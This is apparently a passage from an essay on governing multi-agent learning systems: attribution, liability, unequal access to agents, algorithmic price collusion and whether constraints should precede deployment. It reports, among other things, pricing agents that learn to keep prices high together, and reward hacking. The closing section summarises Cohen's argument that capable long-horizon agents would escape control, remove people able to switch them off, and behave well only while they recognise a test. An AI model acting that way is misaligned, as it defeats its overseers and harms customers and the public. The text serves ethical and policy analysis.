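Zhou and colleagues call a system explainable if it can give an understandable rationale for its output, and interpretable if a person can understand its inner workings. To make trained policies interpretable, some researchers extract decision trees from them. Such a tree might show that a robot goes ahead whenever the other robot has stopped. But explaining why a pedestrian had to wait would require both robots' trees and a record of what each robot observed, and rival owners may not want to share these.

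The best-known way of dividing a joint result among agents is the Shapley value, from game theory. Imagine that the n agents join in one at a time. An agent's Shapley value is the change in the result when it joins, averaged over every possible order:

φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here S runs over all groups of agents that leave out agent i, and v(S) is the result when only the agents in S take part. The values always add up to the difference that the whole group makes.

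In two versions of the pavement example, the pedestrian loses six seconds when both robots push. In the first, one robot pushing alone causes no delay, because the pedestrian can step round it. In the second, one robot pushing alone causes the full six seconds. Each robot's Shapley value is three seconds in both versions. Yet either robot could have prevented the delay by yielding in the first version, and neither could have done so alone in the second. A pedestrian or a court would want to know this difference, but the Shapley values, which are averages, don't show it.

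Someone also has to decide what "not taking part" means. A missing robot could be one that yields, acts at random or stayed in the depot, and each choice gives different numbers. The choice of result matters too, because values calculated from the robots' rewards would show who saved time but leave out the pedestrian. Computation is a further limit, since the number of groups doubles with every added agent and exceeds 10²⁰ for the 67 speed-limit controllers on Interstate 24. Researchers therefore estimate the values from a random sample, and Zhou and colleagues add that even then the method cannot give the precise reason an agent took an action.

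Operators can give more modest explanations. An operator can say which systems took part, what each one observed and did, and, by rerunning the event in a simulator, whether the outcome would have changed if one agent had acted differently. With *DECAF*, an operator can also see how much the utility and fairness estimates each contributed to an allocation. For agents that keep learning, the operator has to store old versions of the policy, since the current one may no longer behave as it did at the time of the event. Hammond and colleagues recommend two kinds of document that would help: "ecosystem graphs", which map the data, models and suppliers that systems share, and "reward reports", which track agents that keep adapting after release.

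A requirement that a policy be readable applies to only one agent, so explaining a joint decision requires compatible records from every agent in the group. Deployers must be responsible for keeping and disclosing those records.

### Who answers for the harm

Suppose the pedestrian falls while both robots are pushing past. The developer left pedestrians out of the reward, and two owners each chose to send a robot down a narrow pavement. The robots did the pushing, but they cannot pay compensation or answer for their conduct. Hammond and colleagues compare such cases with the bystander effect, in which each member of a crowd does less because others could act. Here, neither owner can blame the other's robot, since each robot got more reward by pushing, whatever the other did. Blame is harder to assign when policies that are harmless separately cause harm together.

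Hammond and colleagues identify two legal gaps. The first arises even with a single agent. Liability often requires that somebody failed to take reasonable care, so perhaps nobody is liable if neither the developer nor the user intended the harm or should have expected it. Courts have so far said little about what people ought to expect of AI agents. The second gap concerns how to divide responsibility among the owners of several agents once it is clear who answers for each one.

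For the second gap they suggest the existing doctrine of joint and several liability, which lets an injured person recover the whole loss from any one of those responsible. If three companies are equally liable for a £9,000 injury and one is bankrupt, the pedestrian still receives £9,000, rather than the £6,000 due if each company owed only its own share. The victim does not have to untangle the agents' interactions, and companies have a reason to care whose agents theirs deal with. The doctrine can be hard on a careful company with money whose careless partners have none. It also cannot close the first gap, because it applies only to parties who are already liable. Strict liability, which makes an operator pay for certain harms even if it was not careless, could close that gap, but it might also prevent some useful systems from being deployed.

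None of this works if nobody can tell whose agent was involved. Hammond and colleagues discuss identifiers for agents and shared tools for monitoring and reporting incidents. They expect companies to build the parts that earn revenue, such as communication protocols, and to neglect incident reporting, so government support may be justified. They also call for ways of sharing credit and blame among agents. Shapley values are an obvious way to divide a bill between companies, but they would split it equally in both versions of the pavement example, regardless of what each owner could have prevented.

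The duty to be accountable falls on deployers and developers. Identifiers and logs for each agent, and compatible logs across a group, only help people find out whom to hold to account.

### Unequal access to capable agents

People may soon deal with other people's learning systems through their own agents, and those agents will not be equally good. In *Agentic Inequality*, Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025) use that term for the gaps in power and outcomes that can arise when some people have no AI agents, or have fewer or worse ones than others. Access requires a subscription, an agent that works in the person's language, and the skill to direct it. Quality includes intelligence, reliability, and the ability to use outside tools and databases. The number of agents also matters because someone with many agents can pursue many approaches at once.

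Unequal access to agents differs from older gaps, such as unequal access to the internet, because agents can compete directly, for example when two people's agents negotiate with each other. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) cites early evidence that when unequal agents negotiate, the weaker one predictably loses. The wider effects on wages, markets and politics are still mostly projections, and several factors could limit or offset them. According to Sharp and colleagues, adding more agents that are very alike can bring sharply diminishing returns, and cheap agents may prove good enough for most purposes. A capable agent that fills in forms and claims benefits would most help the people who now struggle with those tasks. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* adds that agents could reduce online platforms' power over their users.

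It lists two remedies that others have proposed and describes both as unlikely to come easily. One is a baseline service that gives everybody a decent agent, and the other is a system of credentials that lets agents deal only with others of similar ability. Credentials could work between private individuals, but they suit consumers badly because a shopper with a weak agent still has to buy from shops, and most large shops will have strong agents. A baseline is more promising, though it would have to rise as the best agents improve, and when it failed, the people relying on it most would be those with few alternatives.

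Differences in the quality of people's agents are not always unjust. People already hire better and worse lawyers and accountants, and a slightly worse deal on a sofa wrongs nobody. People have a much stronger claim when an agent stands between them and something they are already owed, such as a benefit, a medical appointment or a fair hearing. Sharp and colleagues warn that if public services come to assume that applicants have agents, citizens without them will be at a disadvantage, including those who chose not to use one. An authority that redesigns a service this way therefore owes those citizens either a capable agent or a route that works without one. A designer can forbid an agent to exploit a weaker opponent, but such a rule does not provide agents to people who lack them.

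## When compliant agents do wrong together: the case of price collusion

A shopkeeper may normally look at a competitor's prices and change their own in response. Two shopkeepers who agree to keep prices high usually break the law, because their customers lose the benefit of competition. Suppose instead that each shopkeeper lets a learning agent set prices, and the agents reach the same high prices without ever communicating. Customers then pay what a cartel would charge, even though each agent has done only what a seller acting alone may do.

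If this can happen, a group can behave badly even if each agent in it behaves well. The privacy budgets and loan refusals in the previous section caused harm mainly by adding up. Pricing agents also react to each other, so they could learn the harmful behaviour together.

### What simulated sellers learned

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, put two Q-learning agents in a simulated market. Each sells one product that costs 1 to make, and both set a price every period. At prices p₁ and p₂, the first seller sells

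q₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1]

and earns (p₁ − 1) × q₁. The final 1 in the denominator represents customers who buy neither product. If each seller chooses its best price for a single period, given the other's, both charge about 1.47, which is the competitive price. Their joint profit is highest when both charge about 1.92, the monopoly price. The formula gives these profits per period:

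| Prices | Seller A's profit | Seller B's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.47 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Both charge 1.92 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| A undercuts at 1.66, B charges 1.92 | 0.41 | 0.20 |

A would gain about 0.07 once by undercutting B. If B responded by charging 1.47 permanently, A would then lose about 0.11 in every later period. A seller therefore does better to keep the high price if it values next period's profit at more than about 40% of this period's. In the invented pavement example, no threat could make yielding worthwhile for the robots, but here threats can sustain cooperation between the sellers, which harms everyone else.

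Each agent chooses among 15 prices, and its state is the pair of prices from the previous period, so it has 225 states and 3,375 estimates to learn. In the main experiment, the learning rate is 0.15, which means each period's result moves one estimate 15% of the way towards its new target, and the discount factor is 0.95. The agent tries a random price with a probability that starts at 1 and shrinks towards 0, so that each estimate gets about 20 random trials. The agents know nothing about the market in advance, cannot send messages and are not told to collude. A run ends once neither agent's strategy has changed for 100,000 periods.

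On average over 1,000 runs, the agents' profits ended up 85% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. The figure stayed between 70% and 90% when Calvano and colleagues varied the learning rate and how quickly exploration faded. It fell to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs of agents and found an average price of about 1.78, a fifth above the competitive price.

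To find out why neither agent undercut the other, Calvano and colleagues forced one agent, after training, to cut its price for one period. The other agent cut its price in the next period, typically from 1.78 to about 1.54, and both usually returned to their old prices within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of runs, the first agent lost more from the cut than it gained. Most of the excess profit disappeared when the agents had no memory of past prices or gave later profits little weight, as expected if the threat of retaliation kept prices up.

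### German petrol stations

Evidence from real markets is harder to get, because firms rarely disclose how their pricing software works. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied petrol stations in Germany, where such software became widely available in 2017. They could observe the stations' pricing but not which stations used the software, so they inferred adoption from abrupt changes in pricing patterns associated with automation. Most of these changes occurred around the time the software spread.

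Stations that adopt software may differ from others in ways that also affect their margins. Assad and colleagues therefore used whether a station's headquarters had adopted the software to predict whether the station did. This separates the software's effect from the station's own reasons for buying it, as long as headquarters changed nothing else about pricing at the same time.

Margins rose after gas stations adopted algorithmic pricing, but only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two stations, the 2020 version of the paper by Assad and colleagues found no change in margins when one station adopted it and a 28% rise when both did. Because the margin is only part of the price at the pump, the percentage increase in what drivers paid was much smaller.

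The pattern suggests that the software changed how stations competed, because better demand prediction alone should also have benefited stations without competitors. But it doesn't show whether the programs learned by reinforcement, or whether they punished price cuts. A simple program that instantly matched every cut could also discourage rivals from cutting. Two members of the team, Clark and Ershov, concluded that adoption "may have softened competition".

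### Strategy or failed learning

The simulated agents learn slowly. With mid-range settings they needed about 850,000 periods, which is eight years if they change prices every five minutes. Calvano and colleagues reply that profits start to rise long before learning ends, and that firms can train agents in a simulator before using them. But an agent trained in a simulator would then face an unfamiliar rival. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained agents with new partners, excess profit fell from 85% to about 20% of the possible gain. The agents regained most of the lost profit in less than a tenth of the original training time, which would still take months at five minutes a period.

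Another objection is that the result depends on the learning settings. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) cites experiments in which Q-learning agents that explored enough did not collude, and adds that there is no evidence that firms commonly use Q-learning to set prices. But firms can choose how much their agents explore. In *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration*, Conjeaud (2023) proves that, in a class of games that includes price competition, when two firms make this choice strategically, both earn more than the competitive profit in every equilibrium. In the paper's simulations, firms tend to choose more exploration than would maximize their joint profit, which weakens collusion but does not eliminate it.

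The number of available prices also matters. With 100 prices instead of 15, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that prices rose only 24% of the way to the monopoly level. Calvano and colleagues found that agents still earned 70% of the possible excess profit with 100 prices. One study measures price and the other profit, but that difference is too small to explain the gap. One possible reason is that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso stopped training in their replication after 2 million steps, whether or not the agents had finished learning.

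A deeper objection is that prices may be high because the agents failed to learn. An agent usually sees only the profit from the price it charged, not what other prices would have earned. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) describes a comparison in which agents with full feedback reached competitive prices, while agents with partial feedback made statistical mistakes that kept prices high. Such an agent doesn't undercut because it hasn't learned that undercutting is profitable, rather than because it expects retaliation.

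Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested this explanation on their 1,024 pairs. They reproduced the apparent punishment, and a one-period price cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs. But the response was much the same when they forced an agent to *raise* its price, which a cartel would have little reason to punish. They then calculated each agent's most profitable plan against its partner's fixed strategy, allowing for the partner's reactions. On average, this plan earned 17.5% more than the agent's actual behaviour. The agents also did badly against a rival programmed to charge a high price until it was undercut and the competitive price from then on. Within four periods, 77% of them had undercut it, which ended the cooperation.

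Calvano and colleagues reported that about half their runs reached an equilibrium, and that agents in the other runs lost very little by not responding optimally. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso suggest that this check covered only a single price change away from the usual path, so it could miss a plan that profits by staying off that path. In five pairs trained to the original stopping rule, an agent could still gain 10.4% on average by deviating. This is good evidence that retaliation does not fully explain the high prices, at least for simple Q-learning agents, though more sophisticated agents might learn real threats.

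Calvano and colleagues argue that firms would soon drop programs that grossly fail to optimise, so high prices set by mistake should not last. But a seller may not notice a mistake that raises its profits above the competitive level, and customers pay the high price whatever its cause. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves that Q-learning firms can, with positive probability, lock in high prices permanently without communicating. It adds that tests that look for punishment can miss such cases.

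### Pricing by language models

A seller does not have to train a language-model agent at length. The seller can instruct it in ordinary language and use it in many different markets, and *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) points out that this makes such agents plausible candidates for real pricing. Fish and colleagues showed in a 2024 experiment that these agents too can arrive at prices above the competitive level.

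*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) used that experiment's prompts to test pairs of agents running OpenAI's GPT-4o. Each game lasted 300 rounds, compared with hundreds of thousands for Q-learning. The paper labels one prompt "collusive" and the other "competitive", although the system message in both cases only told the model to be a helpful pricing assistant. The wording of a prompt may therefore affect prices even if the seller who writes it doesn't intend that.

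These experiments usually pit identical or nearly identical agents against each other. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) objects that real sellers use different models, prompts and information. Differences in patience could also matter. In the market described above, a seller that valued next period's profit at less than about 40% of this period's would undercut the monopoly price even if its rival threatened to respond by charging the competitive price forever. But sellers who buy the same model from the same supplier may be more alike than their separate ownership suggests. The simulations show that language-model agents can collude, but not how common collusion is among real sellers.

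### Why the law fits badly

Competition law deals with collusion mainly by prohibiting agreements. Human sellers usually have to communicate to keep prices high, and investigators can look for evidence of it. *Learning to Charge More* cites poster sellers on Amazon who agreed on prices and then wrote code to carry out the agreement. The code made no important difference because the sellers had already conspired. If two independent learners keep prices high, there may be no message, shared plan or intention to discover.

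In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that unreasonably restrain trade. In *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (2025), guests of Las Vegas hotels complained that the hotels had licensed the same pricing software and that prices had risen. The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of the case. Even sellers who knowingly follow one another's decisions do not break Section 1 unless they agree to do so, and the court said that antitrust law provides no way to judge the separate licences "in the aggregate". The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in April 2026.

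The Third Circuit allowed a similar claim to proceed on 29 July 2026, in *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.* Guests of Atlantic City casino-hotels alleged that the hotels fed private, up-to-date information on prices and occupancy into shared software, knowing that their competitors did the same, and accepted its recommendations about 90% of the time. They also alleged that rates rose while occupancy fell, even though a casino-hotel with an empty room also loses a potential gambler. The court did not decide whether these allegations were true, but held that they could support an inference of agreement if they were.

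Lawyers disagree about how much the rulings conflict. Goerlich, Powell and colleagues (2026), in *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price Fixing Claims Against Casino Hotels*, see a potential conflict that could reach the Supreme Court. Arnold & Porter, in *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026), considers the rulings largely reconcilable. That seems right, because the Las Vegas guests had dropped their claim that the hotels agreed with one another and had not alleged that the software shared one hotel's private data with another.

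Other American action has focused on shared software. In 2024 the Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, and the two settled in 2025. The National Law Review identifies the use of competitors' current private data as a key risk in that settlement and related ones. According to Economic Liberties' *Ruling on Atlantic City Casino Pricing Algorithm is a Warning Shot*, California passed the Preventing Algorithmic Price Fixing Act in 2025 to clarify that algorithmic collusion violates state law.

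European Union law is somewhat broader. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers "concerted practices" as well as agreements, so sellers can break it by knowingly replacing competition with practical cooperation. In the *Eturas* case of 2016, the operator of a shared booking system had sent travel agencies a message announcing a cap on discounts. The Court of Justice held that agencies that knew of the message could be presumed to have taken part in the cap if they did not distance themselves from it. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines also hold firms responsible for the pricing algorithms they use. Sellers may still adapt independently to their competitors' conduct. Article 102, on abuse of a dominant position, can apply to several firms together without an agreement, but it requires proof that they are jointly dominant and have abused that position.

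Both systems can therefore deal with a common adviser that coordinates sellers. The Third Circuit quoted a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who reasoned that if a person could not lawfully collect every seller's confidential pricing plans and tell them all what to charge, an algorithm probably could not either. Two agents that learn separately from public prices have no such intermediary, and under current law, high prices alone would not make their owners liable.

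### A rule for the pair

Forbidding each agent to punish price cuts would not be enough to make individual rules work, because the ban would miss high prices that come from poor learning. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) shows that high prices can arise even when sellers optimise their own revenue and neither uses threats. The ban would also catch innocent conduct, because competitors are supposed to cut their prices after a rival does.

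The difficulty is partly logical. Suppose two sellers can each charge a high or a low price, and customers are adequately protected as long as at least one price is low. Three of the four combinations are then acceptable, but no pair of separate rules, one for each seller, allows exactly those three. To let either seller charge the high price while the other charges the low one, the rules must permit the high price to both, which also lets both charge it at once. Banning the high price for each seller would prevent the harm but would also forbid two harmless combinations.

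Making each rule depend on the rival's last price does not solve this. If both sellers charged the low price yesterday, the rules allow both to charge the high price today. In a real market, a seller also has to know what counts as a high price, which depends on demand and costs, including costs its rival keeps private.

An agent's behaviour with one partner may also reveal little about its behaviour with another. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso stopped the learning and paired agents from different runs, prices fell from 67% to 13% of the way to the monopoly level. The individual policies had not changed, so inspecting one alone could not have shown which price customers would pay.

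The constraint therefore has to apply to joint behaviour, for instance by limiting how far prices may exceed the competitive level when the sellers' agents operate together. Checking this requires access to all the agents, so it is a task for a regulator or court more than for any one seller. Calvano and colleagues propose that authorities demand suspected pricing algorithms and test them in a simulation of the industry, which they could never do with human managers. Such tests can still miss collusion. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* describes a simulation in which a statistical audit passed colluding agents because the auditor did not know the sellers' true costs, and the agents' prices would have been competitive if those costs had been higher.

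## The argument that constraints must come before deployment

Regulators usually test suspected pricing agents after customers have already paid the high prices. Requiring good behaviour before release would avoid that, and Zhou and colleagues seem to ask for it in their 2023 survey. They write that making the most of multi-agent learning in practice "needs to first address" safety, robustness (coping with disturbances) and generalisation (coping with new settings), and that it also has to "consider the moral constraints of human society".

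The word "first" clearly covers the three technical problems and may or may not cover the moral constraints. The survey does not argue for the order. It says later that the agents' actions can have significant effects in the real world, so design and training should take ethics into account. That is a reason to think about ethics while building a system, but it does not show that release should wait for anything in particular. A fuller argument might run as follows:

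1. An agent whose reward leaves out a norm will break the norm when that pays.
2. Learning agents adapt to one another, so breaches can settle into patterns that are hard to undo.
3. The people exposed to the agents have not agreed to the learning, and some of the harms cannot be repaired.
4. Remedies after release protect those people less well than constraints before it.

Therefore, constraints must be in place before deployment.

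These premises mostly describe what happens, so concluding that constraints must come before deployment also requires a moral principle. A plausible one is that nobody should expose others to a risk without their agreement when reasonable effort or expense beforehand would have reduced it. Few people would reject this principle, but people may disagree a good deal about how much effort or expense is reasonable.

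### When breaking a norm pays

The robots in the pavement example push past because it saves time and their reward doesn't penalize it. Trained agents are less predictable. The simulated cars in the Tartu study sometimes stopped for waiting pedestrians although their reward didn't include yielding, and the pricing agents missed chances to earn more. An agent may therefore keep a norm simply because its training never led it to break the norm for a higher reward.

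This kind of compliance is poor protection, because longer training or a busier street could end it. The argument needs only the weaker premise that nothing reliably stops the agent from breaking the norm, and that better learners are more likely to discover when breaking it increases their reward.

Adding the norm to the reward may not be enough either. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, describes the risk of reward hacking, in which an agent exploits a flaw in its reward function. A robot that loses reward for each complaint might learn to push past people who rarely complain. Designers can also impose constraints outside the reward, as the engineers on Interstate 24 did when they removed forbidden speed limits from the policy's options. So the premise supports having some constraint but does not establish where to put it.

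### How breaches settle

In one way, software is easier to correct than people. A company can send a new policy to a thousand robots overnight, while drivers' habits may take years to change. If breaches are that easy to reverse, there is less reason to prevent them in advance.

Reversal is harder when each robot does best by copying the other, as in the version of the pavement example where complaints reduce a robot's reward by 3 per push. Robots that still yield when the complaints begin will keep yielding, but robots that have already learned to push will keep pushing unless the penalty exceeds 4.

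An operator who owned both robots could avoid this problem by retraining them together, since each would then lose only 2 per meeting, instead of 1 plus the penalty of 3. Two rival operators would have to coordinate to do the same. Late correction is therefore hardest when the learners have separate owners, as with pricing agents that have settled on high prices.

The people around the agents adapt too. If pedestrians learn to step aside, new recordings will show robots pushing past without holding anyone up, and retraining on those recordings will weaken the policy's incentive to yield. Someone with a pram may have stopped using the street and so dropped out of the data, and an overnight update to the robots would not bring that person back.

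### Consent to being learned from

Van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, calls a technology experimental when there is too little experience of its use to judge its benefits and risks. Releasing such a technology is a social experiment, even if its makers don't call it one, because surprises are likely even after every reasonable effort to foresee them.

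The description fits learning agents well. *Mutual Benefit* (2024) observes that much of what self-driving cars do on public roads is collect data, including data on how pedestrians behave. Some systems also choose their own experiments. Bird, Barocas and colleagues warn in *Exploring or Exploiting?* that the risks of such experiments have received too little attention. Suppose a delivery robot keeps learning after release and acts at random in 5% of its 200 daily encounters with people. If half of those random actions are to push past the person, it pushes past five people a day just to see what happens. A robot with a fixed policy does not do this, though its recordings may still be used to train the next version.

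A pedestrian could object to the risk, or to having their behaviour used to train a machine. Medicine handles similar objections by asking for informed consent, and Martin and Schinzinger proposed the same for technology in their 1983 textbook *Ethics in Engineering*. Van de Poel finds this unworkable for three reasons. Nobody can identify everyone a new technology might affect. If all of them had to agree, any one person could veto the technology, however much others stood to gain. And the information people would need to make an informed choice may not exist yet.

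Martin and Schinzinger suggested that a representative group could consent on everyone's behalf. Van de Poel points out that the veto problem may return if the group must be unanimous, and that it is doubtful whether a majority decision would still count as informed consent.

Van de Poel sets out sixteen conditions for a responsible experiment. Instead of individual consent, they require that people know about the experiment, a democratically legitimate body approves it, and those affected can influence it and withdraw. Because a majority might sacrifice a few people for the common good, the conditions also require extra protection for vulnerable people and a fair distribution of hazards and benefits. Withdrawal is hard to arrange when robots use a pavement, since it may be the only route to the bus stop. *Assessing the artificially intelligent workplace* applies the framework to AI at work,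 where withdrawing could mean leaving the job.

Consent matters more when someone imposes a risk that shared rules do not allow. People don't consent to learner drivers, but learners practise under public rules, often with a supervisor, and nobody needs a stranger's permission to walk past them in the ordinary way. Constraints can therefore partly substitute for consent, because a robot that follows the rules of the pavement imposes little that people do not already accept from one another. This is the best reason to think that missing consent calls for early constraints, though it does not answer the complaint about being recorded.

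A broken hip is an irreparable harm, unlike a six-second delay. But bicycles can also break hips, and forbidding everything that could cause irreparable harm would forbid almost everything. Under Van de Poel's more moderate conditions, risks should be contained as far as is reasonable, and harm should be reversible or, failing that, compensated. The possibility of irreparable harm therefore has little bearing on whether robots may behave rudely, but it is a reason for stricter precautions where the harm is severe and reasonably likely.

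### Remedies after release

The prospect of a later remedy can influence behaviour before any harm occurs. A company that expects to pay for injuries has a reason to prevent them, and it probably knows its robots better than a regulator does. This seriously challenges the premise that later remedies protect people less well.

The threat of liability is weakest where the harm is small and widespread. If a fleet delays 10,000 pedestrians a day by six seconds each, the daily loss is nearly 17 hours in total, but nobody has a claim worth bringing. The threat also deters little when the victim cannot tell whose agent was involved, or when the company could not afford to pay.

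Institutions may also be slow. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026) argues that developers can reuse one model across many machines and industries, so robots could spread faster than earlier kinds of automation. The developer controls such a model far from the places the machines affect. The paper presents this as a possibility, not a measured result.

*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) cites an observation that many risks of generative AI became apparent only after wide deployment. This is evidence that late remedies can be slow, but also evidence against relying on early constraints, since designers cannot write a constraint against a risk that nobody has noticed. The argument for setting constraints before deployment is therefore much stronger for harms that designers can foresee.

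### What "before" could mean

The conclusion is ambiguous, because people who want constraints "in place" before deployment may be asking for very different things.

| Reading | What must exist before release | On the narrow pavement |
|---|---|---|
| Norms are specified | A statement of what counts as a breach, and a means of building it into the agents | Designers define "yield" and add it to the reward or restrict the robots' actions |
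| Compliance is tested | Evidence that the agents comply in trials | Both owners' robots meet volunteers on a test pavement and yield often enough |
| Compliance is guaranteed | A proof that breaches cannot occur, or cannot exceed a stated rate | Engineers prove that neither robot can enter a pedestrian's path |

The premise about rewards supports specifying norms, since otherwise agents would comply with them only by luck. The way agents adapt to one another supports testing them, particularly together, because robots that yield when alone may push when they meet one another. Van de Poel's first condition also supports testing, because it requires developers to exhaust other reasonable ways of learning about the risks, such as laboratory and field tests, before they experiment on society.

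The case for demanding a guarantee is strong only when the possible harm is severe and irreparable. Zhou and colleagues report that existing safety methods for multi-agent learning are designed for small numbers of agents and mostly assume an environment that does not change. People constantly change their environment, so a proof based on these assumptions may not hold on a street. Requiring proof that covers everything people might do would keep nearly all learning agents away from the public, including those that set speed limits.

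A safety case falls between a test and a guarantee. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a structured rationale that AI systems are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. For example, a developer might argue that a system is completely incapable of causing one. Requiring a safety case is sensible where a catastrophe is possible, but it would be excessive for a robot that is unlikely to do anything worse than block a doorway.

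For most systems, then, the argument supports specifying the norms designers already know about and testing for serious breaches, but not waiting for a guarantee before deployment.

### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that people can easily change a technology while it is new, but do not yet know enough about its effects to justify doing so. Yet "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

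The argument for early constraints rests on the difficulty of making changes late. It accounts less fully for what designers don't know at the start. How much these gaps in knowledge matter depends on the norm. A designer needs no special foresight to know that people dislike being pushed past. Simulation also makes some failures easier to discover than they would be with other technologies. The Tartu researchers, for instance, found cars driving over occupied crosswalks before any of those cars had reached a real street. Designers are much less likely to foresee what happens when several companies' agents meet, or what people will come to expect of a machine in a new role.

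One response is to try harder to predict. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) proposes exploring, as early as possible, the futures a technology might bring and the regulations people in them would accept. Van de Poel is more doubtful, because surprises will remain and prediction can draw attention to thrilling but unlikely dangers. His example is "grey goo", a scenario in which tiny self-copying robots consume all the matter on the planet. The early debate about which lives a self-driving car should save in an unavoidable accident may be a milder case, since the more ordinary problem of a car failing to stop at a crossing is probably more common.

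Collingridge's own answer relied less on prediction. According to Genus and Stirling, he recommended keeping several options open, preferring technologies whose performance suffers little from mistakes, and minimising the "control cost", the cost of remedying a mistaken decision. He distrusted projects with long lead times, large units and specialised infrastructure, because they are expensive to reverse.

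An operator of delivery robots could follow this advice by starting on a few streets, keeping a tested way to stop the fleet, and storing the previous policy so it can be restored. The operator should also avoid persuading the city to rebuild its pavements around the robots. These constraints all come before deployment, and none requires knowing which harm will occur. Collingridge's dilemma therefore weakens the demand to specify every norm in advance, but it gives more reason to require that operators be able to change a deployment after it begins.

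A gradual release also eases the dilemma, because a company can learn a lot from running its robots on ten streets before a thousand cities depend on them. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) stresses that Collingridge did not think the dilemma insurmountable. The paper attributes the dilemma to human decisions and institutions, which people can change.

Somebody still has to decide when to change course, and Collingridge wanted interest groups to share that power, each with a veto. A few groups can negotiate, unlike a million individual pedestrians. But Genus and Stirling object that he never explained how to decide in advance who counts as affected, and a group nobody thought of would have no veto.

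### Norms that form in use

Some norms form only after a technology appears. In *Ethics from Within* (2019), Kudina and Verbeek studied online discussions about Google Glass, a pair of glasses with a built-in camera and display, and found people working out new meanings of privacy as they discussed the device. A designer who had specified "respect privacy" beforehand would have been relying on an idea that the device was changing.

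People may also have no settled view on whether a passer-by should help a delivery robot stuck on a kerb, or whether the robot may wait in a shop doorway when it rains. Any rule written before release would be a guess, and a rigid rule could prevent a better norm from developing.

This is a good reason to leave some social norms open, but it does not apply equally to other requirements. We can decide before any custom develops that robots should not injure people or disclose when residents are away from home. Kudina and Verbeek also propose a modest form of anticipation, based on evidence of how people are already responding, rather than simply waiting.

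Waiting for norms to emerge has a further problem. If the robots always push, people may learn to stand aside and eventually see that as good manners. That norm would come more from the robots' persistence than from anything pedestrians would have agreed to at the start. Robots that yield at first, even too often, would leave people freer to decide that the robots need not yield.

### The cost of waiting

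Delaying a useful system also harms people. If learned speed-limit controllers prevented two crashes a month, six months of extra checks would allow twelve crashes that the controllers could have prevented. On crashes alone, the checks would be worthwhile only if they prevented more than twelve over the life of the system. Delay can also postpone learning. Van de Poel cites the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who argued that efforts to anticipate and prevent risks often reduce the ability to cope with unexpected ones.

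The comparison is fairest when the same people bear the risks and receive the benefits, as drivers on a motorway largely do. Delivery robots that push past pedestrians on the pavement benefit the customers, who get their parcels sooner. A large total benefit does not by itself make this arrangement acceptable, and van de Poel's requirement of a fair distribution would count against it.

The harm done by delay also depends on what has to happen before release. Specifying a known norm might take weeks and a series of trials might take months, but a complete guarantee might never come. This harm is therefore a strong objection to requiring guarantees for beneficial everyday systems, but it hardly justifies leaving pedestrians out of the reward function.

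In *Three Principles for Testing Safety Critical Robotics and AI In Public*, Millar and Heppner (2023) ask why societies protect the subjects of medical tests, even in desperate times, but not the people around robots and AI systems being tested in public. Their three principles are to report harmful events so that the public can scrutinise them, to adopt practices for informed consent, and to have practices for ending an experiment. They do not want randomised trials, or to make every developer run onerous tests before release. All three principles can operate while a system is in use, but a developer has to set them up before deployment.

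Competition makes even a short delay harder, because a company that waits may lose customers to one that does not. A public rule that applied to every company would remove much of that disadvantage, which is a reason not to leave the decision to each developer.

### Agents that nobody can safely test

Some researchers want one class of system to be constrained before it is even developed. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024), Cohen, Kolt and colleagues propose that governments forbid developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents and strictly control the resources needed to build them. Such an agent is an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer whichever plan it expects to serve a given goal better over a long period. In a 2024 interview with the Center for AI Policy, Cohen named reinforcement learners with long horizons as the central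 example.

Cohen argues that an advanced reinforcement learner will probably be very good at maximising its reward, and that maximising reward over a long period means removing anything that might interrupt it, including people who could switch the agent off. A capable enough agent would therefore probably try to escape human control.

Cohen argues that testing cannot safely reveal such a tendency. If testers give the agent a real opportunity to escape, it may take it. If they give it a fake one, a capable agent may recognise the test and behave well until release. Years of success with agents that were fooled would give testers little evidence about the first agent that recognises the test. The possible harm includes human extinction, which could not be remedied afterwards. Cohen would relax the ban once researchers knew how to verify that such agents were safe.

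The conclusion depends on assumptions that Cohen sets out in the interview. The agent must form hypotheses at least as well as people do and act rationally when uncertain. It must also consider it possible that interfering with the source of its reward would bring more reward, and be able to test this without losing much. A successful takeover must also be possible. Delivery robots and speed-limit controllers do not meet these conditions.

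Not every advanced learner would have a reason to influence the outside world. Cohen has proposed an agent that works with a person in a sealed room and maximizes only the reward it receives before the door opens. Any effect it had outside would come too late to change that reward. Cohen acknowledges that the isolation would make such an agent inconvenient for some commercial uses.

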